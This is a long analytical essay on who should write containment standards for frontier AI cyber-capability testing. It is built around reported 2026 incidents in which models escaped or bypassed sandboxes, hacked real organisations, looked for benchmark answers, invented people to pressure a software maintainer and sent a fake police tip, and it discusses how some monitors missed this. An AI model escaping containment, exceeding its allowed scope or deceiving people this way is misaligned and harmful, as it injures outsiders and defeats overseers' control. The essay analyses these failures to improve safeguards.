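# Who should set containment standards for frontier model testing

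## What does a containment standard have to settle?

A containment standard for frontier model testing is a rule about how to keep an AI system from affecting the outside world during a test. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that develop them (labs), private firms that the labs hire, and several governments all run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. Some of these tests cover skills that would be dangerous if misused, such as breaking into computer networks. In 2026 several cyber tests reached real organisations and people, and no common rule existed for containing them. It is hard to judge which institution should write such a rule without knowing what it would have to cover.

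### Why evaluators take the safeguards off

An evaluation of a dangerous skill is closer to a practical exam than to a questionnaire. In one common format, "capture the flag", evaluators give the model a fictional scenario, tell it that a piece of secret information (the flag) sits on another machine in the network, and ask it to break in and retrieve the flag (PBS, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). The model works as an agent, which means it picks an action, sees the result and picks the next one without a person approving each step. A language model on its own only produces text, so evaluators connect it to software tools that run the commands it writes, and sometimes to the open internet.

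Evaluators also remove safeguards. Developers train publicly released models to refuse certain requests, and separate filters block others. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task, and evaluators want to know what a criminal who got around the refusals could do with the model. The *Incident Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI, describes "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) treats running a model without its release safeguards as standard practice in cyber evaluations.

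According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a success in a test sets a lower bound on a model's capability. A model that has found a certain class of vulnerability, for example, can do at least that much. A failure is much less informative, because the model may lack the skill, or it may have lacked a tool, refused, or underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Every restriction on the test may widen the gap between what the model achieves and what it can really do. An evaluator who wants to keep that gap small therefore ends up testing a capable model with good tools and few of the usual safeguards, so any remaining restraint has to come from the test environment.

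### What containment consists of

Containment is the set of technical and organisational measures that keep a model's actions inside the evaluation environment, meaning the computers, networks, accounts and tools available to it during a test. The most familiar measure is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which a model can run code without reaching outside systems. The AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which accompanied a set of free sandboxing tools, sorts isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model gets and whether it can execute code. Host isolation keeps the model from escaping into the machine that runs the sandbox. Network isolation controls its contact with other systems, including the internet. A test can be strict on one axis and loose on another, so an outsider learns little from being told only that a test was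 "sandboxed".

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, take a wider view. They treat a sandbox as a whole experiment with eight parts, which they write as *S* = (*U*, *E*, *B*, *C*, *M*, *I*, *A*, *R*). In a capture-the-flag test:

- *U* is the model under test, and *E* the imitation network it attacks.
- *B* is the boundary around them.
- *C* covers the inputs that evaluators can vary, such as the weaknesses they plant in the target.
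- *M* is the monitoring, and *I* the means of intervening, such as a switch that cuts the connection.
- *A* is the evidence that survives afterwards.
- *R* is the risk that remains despite all of this.

This list is useful to anyone drafting a rule because it includes seven items besides the containment barrier. A lab with an excellent barrier but no usable logs could not show that the barrier had held.

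How much containment is enough depends on the test. The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* describes the principle as "matching containment to the risk of the work", and under the sandboxing toolkit, senior managers and technical leads decide case by case how to apply it. That seems sensible inside one organisation, but it is vague as a standard for many, because two teams can choose quite different containment for the same risk and an outsider cannot tell which got it wrong.

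*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reports that general frameworks for managing risk exist, but the field lacks a tested protocol for evaluations with modified safeguards. Such a protocol would cover containment, checks on outgoing traffic, the scope of the test, oversight, audit and the conditions for stopping. Evaluators would also have to make a containment argument for each set-up, naming the tools, privileges, outgoing connections and assumed threats, and giving "a measured or justified escape bound". The bound is demanding because it requires a defensible limit on the chance or extent of an escape, while most descriptions of a sandbox only list its features.

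### Isolation against fidelity

The most contested technical choice is how closely a test should resemble the real conditions it stands for, which is called its fidelity. An attacker using a model will have internet access to look up documentation, download software and study the target. A model tested without internet access may fail at a task it would complete for an attacker, and the lab may then release the model based on a misleadingly low score.

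Technology companies have for decades kept the sandboxes in which they test malware and mobile apps physically apart from the internet, according to 杨's report for a Chinese financial news site, *AI模型"越狱"事件频发，网络安全测试标准面临重构*. Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, a private company that labs pay to evaluate their models, wants to loosen that separation for AI. He thinks some models may need controlled access to realistic online environments that include the real internet, because a benchmark is informative only when its conditions are close to those of the real threat. Lahav has a stake in the matter, since Irregular's own configuration errors contributed to some of the 2026 incidents and the firm is now working with others in the security industry on new testing standards. But the argument does not depend on who makes it, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) had acted on the same reasoning.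 In the test that led to its own incident, AISI gave agents internet access to mirror an attacker's tools (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

The case for isolation starts with who carries the risk. Labs and governments benefit from a more accurate score, while a stray test harms people who never agreed to take part. Agents are also harder to contain than malware samples, because a sample follows its author's code while an agent chooses its own route to the goal. Controls on an agent's internet access are therefore only as good as somebody's foresight about those routes. 杨 also cites Federico Charosky, founder of the Scottish security company Quorum Cyber, who is more cautious than Lahav. But Charosky is less arguing for isolation than observing that models are already being tested on the internet, by design or by accident, and that the damage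 has begun. A change of practice at the AI Security Institute (AISI) is better evidence. After some agents used their access against real systems, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Before resuming them, it tightened the controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and rethought how it designs the tests. These changes fall short of isolation, however, since AISI did not give up connected testing altogether.

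The disagreement is probably narrower than it looks. If an isolated model captures the flag, the evaluator has learned that it can do the task without the internet. Only a failure in isolation leaves open whether a connection would have made the difference. Evaluators could therefore run the closed test first and consider a connection only where the model fails and a real decision depends on why. This would reduce the number of connected tests, though some would still be needed. It would also leave some questions of fidelity open. It is unclear how far a capability that appears in one context carries over to another, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* also warns. Capturing a flag on a simplified network may overstate what the model would achieve against a company with alert defenders.

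Cyber ranges, closed networks built for practising attack and defence, offer some realism and some containment. Singh and colleagues credit them with allowing realistic adversarial experiments under containment, but deny that a range alone can support a claim that a system is safe to deploy. Their framework treats realism and containment as separate assumptions behind any test result, and holds that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. On that view, neither realism nor containment can make up for a lack of the other, so a standard would need a minimum for each.

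### A test against a fictional company

A lab might hire a testing firm to find out whether a new model can break into a business. The firm invents a company, gives it a website, a few servers and a database, hides a flag for the model to find, and writes the instructions. The lab then runs the model with its safeguards off. Anthropic and Irregular had this kind of arrangement. The Record reports that in one of their tests, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model got into the real company's systems. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that OpenAI has acknowledged a similar coincidence of names in an Irregular test. Setting up such a test involves several decisions that a rule could settle in advance.

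A containment standard first has to settle network access. It can make "closed" the default, name who may open a connection and to which addresses, and require a check of the actual network setup before the test begins. The check matters because the setup can differ from its description. Testers had told Anthropic's models that they had no internet access when they did. An instruction in a prompt is a poor substitute for blocking the connection, and the Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* warns against relying on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards alone.

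Credentials are the passwords, keys and accounts that a model holds or could find. The rule has to limit what each one unlocks and how long it lasts, so that a leaked key stops working within a day. It should also cover resources that nobody meant to give the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes testing whether agents could obtain computing power beyond what their developers granted them.

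Someone also has to check every invented company name, web address and email account against real ones, and check again whenever the test is rerun, because an unused address may have acquired an owner in the meantime. Web addresses can be made partly safe by using endings such as ".test" and ".example", which the internet's technical community reserved decades ago so that nobody can register them. But a company website ending in ".example" looks fake, which makes the test somewhat less realistic, and a model that recognises the situation as staged may behave differently.

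Live monitoring means that a person or a program watches the test while it runs and can raise an alarm. The alternative is to search the records later, which can leave an incident undiscovered for months. In August 2026 Anthropic identified one that dated from January. 杨 reports that OpenAI now aims to alert its security team within 30 minutes of unusual behaviour by its most capable unreleased models. Whoever sets the standard would have to decide whether 30 minutes is fast enough for a model that can act in seconds, and whether the same limit applies to contractors.

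An alarm is of little use unless someone has the authority to stop the test. The standard should name that person, preferably someone who is not responsible for meeting the release date. It should also specify whether the lab can halt a test running on a contractor's machines, and require the lab and the contractor to rehearse the shutdown.

A standard also has to settle what counts as a reportable incident, who must be told, and how soon. Victims can't be relied on to report incidents, because they may not know about them. In two of Anthropic's first three cases, the affected organisations did not know their systems had been entered until Anthropic told them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). Reports also help other labs find their own problems. Alspach notes in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*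 (2026) that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI first disclosed an incident. Irregular, by contrast, declined to tell Martin whether the same flaw had affected other clients, and no rule required it to.

Finally, a standard has to settle who is responsible when a lab and a contractor share the work. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* traces the models' route to the internet to a third-party evaluation environment, and Xinhua attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic took full responsibility afterwards, which was honourable but did not settle who should have checked the connection beforehand. The Record also raises the possibility of criminal liability under computer misuse laws. A workable rule would make one party responsible for the containment boundary and require the other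 to verify it in writing before the model starts.

### Four kinds of rule

People use the word "standard" for documents of very different force.

| Kind of rule | Who stands behind it | What follows if an organisation ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | One body that publishes its advice | Nothing directly |
| Agreed best practice | Several organisations that have settled on a common approach | Some damage to reputation |
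| Consensus standard | A formal standards organisation, after drafting, comment and a vote | A failed audit or a lost contract, where a customer or a law requires compliance |
| Regulation | A legislature, or an authority with legal powers | Orders, fines or prosecution |

The same sentence about short-lived passwords could appear in all four kinds of document, and a document's label is an unreliable guide to which kind it is. Martin reports that Irregular is preparing a white paper on "best practices" for containment. It will be a vendor's guidance until other organisations sign up to it. Several bodies did agree on the first best practice document from an international network of national AI institutes, whose members include Japan, Kenya, the UK and the US. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced its completion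 in July. An older example from industry is the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on early best practices for safety evaluations.

A document can also move from one row of the table to the next. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) aims to develop practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", but states that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

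### Four jobs and four candidates

Somebody has to write the rule, and somebody has to adopt it by putting it into a company's procedures, a contract or a law. Somebody also has to check that practice matches the rule, and somebody has to enforce it when the check finds a breach. Specialists call the checking conformity assessment when it takes the form of audit, inspection or accreditation. In many industries, different bodies do these jobs.

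A body that can write a containment rule may not be able to enforce it or check compliance. AISI has the staff to write one, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power even to compel companies to share their models and relies on the labs' goodwill. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that outside assessors try to break out of a lab's sandbox, review what can leave it and inspect the activity logs. The details they would need to see would also help an intruder, so developers may hesitate to share them even with assessors working on site.

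Four kinds of body could plausibly write a containment standard. Testing firms and individual labs run the evaluations and could each publish their own rules. AI developers form and fund lab consortia, such as the Frontier Model Forum, to agree on common practice. National AI institutes, such as AISI, test advanced models on behalf of governments. Formal standards organisations, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its European counterpart CEN-CENELEC, adopt standards through a set procedure of drafting, comment and voting.

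The candidates differ on four criteria: speed, independence, technical expertise and authority. Speed is how quickly a body can turn a known problem into a usable rule, and how quickly it can revise that rule after a new kind of failure. Because models improve within months, the revision may matter more than the first edition. Independence is freedom from the parties that the rule would bind. Relying on those parties for money threatens it, and so does relying on them for access, because an institute that sees new models only with a lab's consent could lose that access by offending the lab. Technical expertise means experience building and running frontier model evaluations and seeing them go wrong, rather than general knowledge of security. Authority is whatever gives others a reason to comply, whether law, contract or professional respect.

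These qualities rarely occur together. The labs and the firms they pay have much of the hands-on knowledge of testing frontier models, but they are also the ones whose conduct the rule is supposed to govern.

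## What went wrong in the tests of 2026?

In 2026, tests by or for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and AISI all affected people or computer systems that were not part of them. In one case, OpenAI's models broke through a barrier, but in most of the others there was no barrier, either by mistake or because the testers had chosen not to use one.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that the agent was one of its own. OpenAI had been testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it never meant to release, on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires models to find and exploit software weaknesses. The models had no direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), they reached the internet through a previously unknown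 flaw in supporting software, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's answers.

The weeks before the Hugging Face break-in matter more to anyone drafting a rule than the break-in itself. OpenAI described them in an August technical report. In late May, an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff investigated and advised that there was no need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked a shared internal service offline, and responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. When OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, Hugging Face had already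 stopped the intrusion and told the public.

OpenAI made its own announcement on 21 July, one day after making the connection, so a reporting deadline would hardly have changed the outcome, but a rule about alerts might have. The staff on call in June made a judgement that may have looked reasonable at the time. A containment standard could have removed the need for that judgement, for example by requiring any run with unexplained network activity to be halted until someone outside the team clears it. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

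The benchmark itself contributed. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another on a message board they had improvised. An agent trained to persist is likely to try another route if it can't succeed by the intended one. A containment standard should therefore cover whether tasks have solutions, which is also a question of test quality.

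Besides the Hugging Face break-in, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate OpenAI incident from the same month, which the company had described a day earlier. A pre-release model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and OpenAI paused the model.

### One testing firm, four labs

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cyber evaluations. It found three incidents across six runs, all involving an environment that Irregular had provided. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the open connection. In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Anthropic's model, Claude, reached a database with several hundred rows of that company's live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real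 systems ran during the hour or so it was online. In the sixth, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began. It wrote to Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. A week from discovery to publication is quick, but the earliest of these incidents happened in April.

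The fourth incident, from January, took even longer to report. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, more than seven months later. The first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found only in August while gathering records for an outside reviewer. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Few organisations could search on that scale. Logging rules also partly determine what anyone can find out later, because organisations can't search records they didn't keep.

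By 7 August, models from two other Irregular clients, Meta and OpenAI, had also compromised outside organisations during tests with the firm, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* quotes OpenAI as blaming a "testing environment misconfiguration". Irregular stressed that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", which is fair, since the test environment had left the models a way out. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the clash of names to a human oversight, saying the firm had believed that no real organisation matched the name.

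Google's case was the last to become public. In May, Irregular ran a test in which Google's Gemini models reached the open internet and broke into three companies' servers, reportedly without retrieving any information. Google confirmed this in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Until then, Google had been one of the few labs without a disclosed lapse (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

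About seven weeks passed between Anthropic's message to Irregular and the news about Google. A firm that works for competing labs may owe each of them confidentiality, which discourages it from speaking publicly about a fault they share. A standard could override that confidentiality by requiring the firm to warn every client and every affected outsider by a fixed date.

### Connections left open on purpose

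In the AI Security Institute (AISI) incident, AISI had opened the network connection deliberately. It was comparing a new cyber range with an older one, and ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations, across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

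The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system, and staff shut the runs down within an hour. AISI published its account on 4 August. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

AISI admitted that it had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as capabilities advanced. A standard could address this by making permission for a connection expire whenever a more capable model arrives. AISI also admitted that it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had assumed that their training made such an instruction unnecessary. Here too, the tasks were partly to blame, since errors in the prompt led some agents to believe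 that no legitimate solution existed.

Anthropic's October disclosure concerned much smaller harms, but one of its main examples came from a test that did not involve hacking. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a task in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder and filed a made-up tip through the police form. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms.

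An Anthropic model sent a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police, whose system marked it as spam. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police still criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them. The public learned of the tip on 9 October, twelve weeks after it was sent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this with other cases, including some where Claude exploited a basic software flaw on an outside server or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic rates the impact as minimal, and it has suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations.

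A list of forbidden actions always omits whatever its author did not think of. A rule could instead let a model read real websites during a test but not send them anything unless someone has approved that kind of action. The October cases also suggest that a standard limited to cyber evaluations would be too narrow. Some of them arose while Anthropic's staff were using Claude for internal work, which a rule about testing might not cover.

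### Who noticed, and how long it took

| Test | Who ran it | Internet access | Who noticed | Time to publication | Decision a rule could have settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | OpenAI | Gained by the models | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 8 days after the intrusion ended | Which alerts stop a run |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta models in Irregular's environment | The labs with Irregular | Accidental | Anthropic found its cases in old records | Anthropic: 3 to more than 7 months; OpenAI and Meta: public by 7 August | Who checks the connection and the invented names |
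| Google's Gemini | Irregular | Accidental | The *Wall Street Journal* made it public | About 4 months | Who must warn a contractor's other clients |
| AISI's cyber ranges | AISI | Deliberate | AISI's general security monitoring | 10 days after the first action | Who must justify a connection, and who watches it |
| Anthropic's web tasks (the police tip) | Anthropic | Deliberate | Anthropic | 12 weeks | What a model may do on real websites |

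The organisations mostly published quickly once they knew about the incidents. OpenAI took a day to publish about the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic and AISI each took about a week to publish their first reports. Most of the delay in Anthropic's cases came before discovery, while nobody was looking. A deadline that starts at discovery would have done little for the people affected in January or April, and it would give labs a small reason not to look. Live monitoring and regular searches of old records would have helped more. The Google case may be an exception, since the public record does not show when Google or Irregular first knew.

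Nearly everything known about these incidents comes from the organisations that ran the tests, all of which, including AISI, had reputations to protect. OpenAI and Anthropic have brought in METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to examine their cases, and AISI said it intended to do the same. Those reviews were voluntary, and METR's access at Anthropic depends on an agreement with the company, initially for eight weeks.

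### How a small rate adds up

Ten runs in 122 is about 8%. That figure comes from one unusually permissive experiment, so it isn't a reliable estimate for testing in general. But labs run so many evaluations that even a far lower rate would cause trouble.

Suppose that each run has an independent chance *p* of causing an incident. The chance that *n* runs are all safe is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one incident is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.1%, that chance is about 63% over 1,000 runs and above 99% over 5,000. Anthropic's first review alone covered 141,006 runs. Six of them caused incidents, roughly one in 23,500, and across those six Claude entered the systems of three organisations.

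A numerical limit on escapes would be demanding. By the same formula, a lab that wanted to keep the chance of any incident in 1,000 runs below 1% would need a rate of about one in 100,000 per run. A common statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* runs without an incident, one can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*. To demonstrate the required rate this way, the lab would need about 300,000 clean runs of the same model in the same environment, and it would probably have a new model before it finished. A credible limit would therefore have to rest mainly on the design of the barrier, such as the absence of any physical connection to the internet.

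Real runs, however, are not independent. They share an environment, so one open connection exposes all of them, and they often share a model and a task. Four of Anthropic's six bad runs came from a single evaluation and hit the same company. Agents can also affect later runs. AISI found that one agent had left accounts and instructions online that others used, and OpenAI's agents shared discoveries through their message board. AISI's ten runs are therefore not ten independent measures of how often a model misbehaves, and most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity.

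Rules should
 account for failures that are not independent, because the arithmetic changes. Suppose one in ten batches of 1,000 runs has a faulty environment, 1% of the runs in a faulty batch go wrong, and no others do. The average rate is still 0.1%. The chance of an incident in any given batch is only about 10%, instead of 63%, but a faulty batch produces around ten incidents. Most batches look safe, which is likely to make testers complacent. But checking the environment beforehand could prevent all ten incidents, and halting after the first could prevent most of the rest.

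### Setup or model behaviour?

The more reassuring view of 2026 is that careless configuration caused the incidents and ordinary security practice would have prevented them. Irregular's cases fit this view well. Nobody had confirmed that the environment was closed, and the search for a real company with the fictional name had failed. Once Claude was connected, it needed only basic techniques to break in. Anthropic's first report in July called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly describes the cause as "not a model deciding to break out". Such errors also seem to be common. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a search of recent internal evaluations found various sandbox misconfigurations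 that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

Even OpenAI's case involved ordinary lapses, such as a login that many research jobs shared and the decision to let the June run continue. But OpenAI had built a barrier to isolate its models, and The Record calls that case a genuine sandbox escape, in contrast to Irregular's. By July, the possibility of an escape should not have surprised anyone. In April, Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic had told Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape from a sandbox. The model succeeded, and then also published details of what it had done.

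The opposing view is that the models' own behaviour was part of the problem, so rules about configuration are not enough. By September Anthropic largely agreed. Its July report had relied on what Claude wrote while working, which was that it believed the real internet was a simulation. Anthropic now regretted making such strong claims on that basis. Its researchers edited the evidence Mythos 5 had seen and restarted it from points in the original record. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic named two faults, "biased reasoning" in favour of carrying on and "recklessness" in pursuit of the task. In a simulated task whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly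 30% for two newer models.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 had nine bad runs out of 43 (21%) in AISI's tests. GPT-5.6 Sol had one in 35 (about 3%), and the other five models had none in a combined 44. All the models had the same open internet access, so the setup alone does not easily explain the difference. The comparison is rough because agents reused what earlier ones had left behind, so one bad run could lead to another. The 44 clean runs are also compatible with a true rate of more than 6%.

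In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the AISI incident using simulated replicas. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results, although the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior", after the genie that grants a wish without regard for what the wisher meant.

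One objection is that a replica really is a simulation, so a model that attacks people in it because it thinks they are simulated is right that they are, though perhaps for bad reasons. Anthropic is also cautious about how far its replications apply to the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that evaluators should still count such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure. Their argument is stronger, mainly because the same model had already tried to deceive a real person in July.

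The experiments also show which additions to a rule might work. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as a real company and attacked it anyway, but it did this much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A clear statement of scope in the prompt is therefore worth requiring and easy to add, though the results for Mythos 5 show that evaluators can't rely on it. A rule should also specify the type of monitoring it requires. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after a run, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning convinced it that the environment was simulated. A different monitor, which blocks actions while a test runs, caught such behaviour reliably.

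Configuration rules are the obvious place to start, because they would probably have prevented most of the incidents on this list. Anthropic still believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and blocking outside connections by default would have stopped AISI's agents from reaching anyone. But some tests will still need a connection, and the rules can't be relied on to contain a model that can defeat the barrier, as OpenAI's did. AISI (2026) concludes that an evaluation environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. On that principle, a model's record can be a reason to tighten containment but not to relax it.

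The rule-maker's job also differs under the two views. Any competent security body could require someone to check the connection, the names and the logins before a test begins. But only a body that had watched models like Mythos 5 misbehave could decide which alerts should stop a run or how much stricter containment should be for such models, and it would have to revise its answers when the next one arrives.

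## Can testing firms and individual labs write the rules?

Most people who have watched frontier models misbehave in tests work for the labs or for firms the labs hire. They also wrote rules quickly after the 2026 incidents. Anthropic set conditions for its outside testers within six weeks of starting its review, and OpenAI set new rules for its own research in August and had tightened them by November. Irregular, whose test environment played a part in several of the incidents, promised a white paper.

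### A small firm with large clients

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023 under the name Pattern Labs. Before releasing a model, labs hire Irregular to find out what an attacker could do with it. According to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*, the company has about 35 employees, and its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In September 2025 it announced $80 million in funding at a $450 million valuation. It therefore depends on a handful of labs for its testing work, and on investors who presumably expect those labs to buy more testing.

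In a typical job, Irregular runs thousands of simulated attacks on the model awaiting release and on at least one other model for comparison. It usually has 48 to 72 hours to finish, so a containment rule that added two days of checks could double the length of a job.

Irregular's methods already shape how labs judge their models. Irregular says it took part in the security evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, using SOLVE, its system for scoring the difficulty of cyber tasks. A month later it described a testing platform that several leading labs were using. Globes reports that the firm also claims to have influenced the testing of OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as users of both its tests and its research conclusions. Lahav had also helped write a set of security levels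 for protecting AI models from theft. So a private firm's choices about scenarios and scoring can become common practice without anyone voting on them. But a fault in one firm's environment then reaches several labs at once, as it did in 2026.

### What Irregular promised

After the incidents, Irregular disabled the faulty evaluation and reviewed its logs. It promised more manual review of what models do during tests, several layers of detection, and an internal team to challenge the firm's assumptions about containment. It also plans to document each test's setup with the client, to avoid another misunderstanding, and to recheck invented names before every run. "We still have a lot to improve," Nevo said in the Calcalist article of that title.

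Irregular's account is most useful on monitoring. Ordinary security software looks for signs of an attack, but in a cyber evaluation the model is supposed to attack, so existing tools flag most of its legitimate work. A useful monitor has to be designed around the particular test so that it can distinguish an attack on the imitation network from an attack on an outsider's system. A general security body might have required an alert for any suspicious activity, which would have been nearly useless here.

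Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after the model had taken hundreds of turns. At a rate of one in 10,000, 5,000 independent runs would have a 39% chance of producing at least one incident.

The white paper was meant to turn these lessons into best practices for the industry, with internet access during pre-release tests as a main subject. Irregular does not appear to have published it by early December 2026. The position paper it published in the summer was about the uneven abilities of AI in cyberattacks. So Irregular's containment standard is still a list of intentions. It is unclear whether the white paper will make isolation the default, or which incidents testing firms would be expected to report.

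### Rules the labs wrote

The labs have published more concrete rules, though the earliest, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), barely covers containment. It appeared on 29 May, about six weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI hoped it would inform national and international standards. Under the playbook, testers should state what claim a test supports, describe the tools, budget and safeguards, and check for distortions such as cheating, refusals and deliberate underperformance.

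It contains no rule on isolation or internet access. It mentions web browsing because a model might find the answers online, and impossible tasks because they make a model look weaker than it is. Both turned out to be safety problems in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had identified them in advance but treated them as threats to score accuracy.

The playbook also encourages more demanding tests. OpenAI cites an AISI evaluation in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. OpenAI counts it as a measurement failure when a tester could have drawn out a capability but didn't. This advice helps testers get accurate scores, but longer runs with better tools also give a model more opportunities to leave the test environment, so the playbook should have included a containment rule.

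Anthropic published a rule for testers on 31 August, when it resumed outside cyber tests. It asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. On a plain reading, that includes government bodies such as AISI as well as paid contractors.

The default is a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only permitted connection is to the model itself, and testers should keep its access keys outside the sandbox. They should verify this configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, offline and under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Each task must be solvable. During the test, a monitor given the permitted scope tracks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes out of scope, the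 monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

Anthropic specifies that testers should write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt, because that instruction applies whether or not a connection is open. If they instead write "You do not have internet access" and this turns out to be false, they have misinformed the model, which may then take the real internet for part of the simulation.

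These practices would probably have prevented most of the incidents in Irregular's environment, but they have gaps. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester decide case by case whether they could reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope, but Anthropic doesn't define "reliably". Anthropic also sets no deadline for telling victims. The practices cover only cyber evaluations, so they wouldn't apply to a test like the one that produced the false murder tip, although Anthropic plans to extend the guidance. Anthropic names no outside body to check whether its partners comply.

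OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, concentrated on the company's own research. It required stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model, and described network barriers designed so that a single breach does not open a route to the internet. If monitors find a likely violation of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when on-call staff examined an alert and let the run continue.

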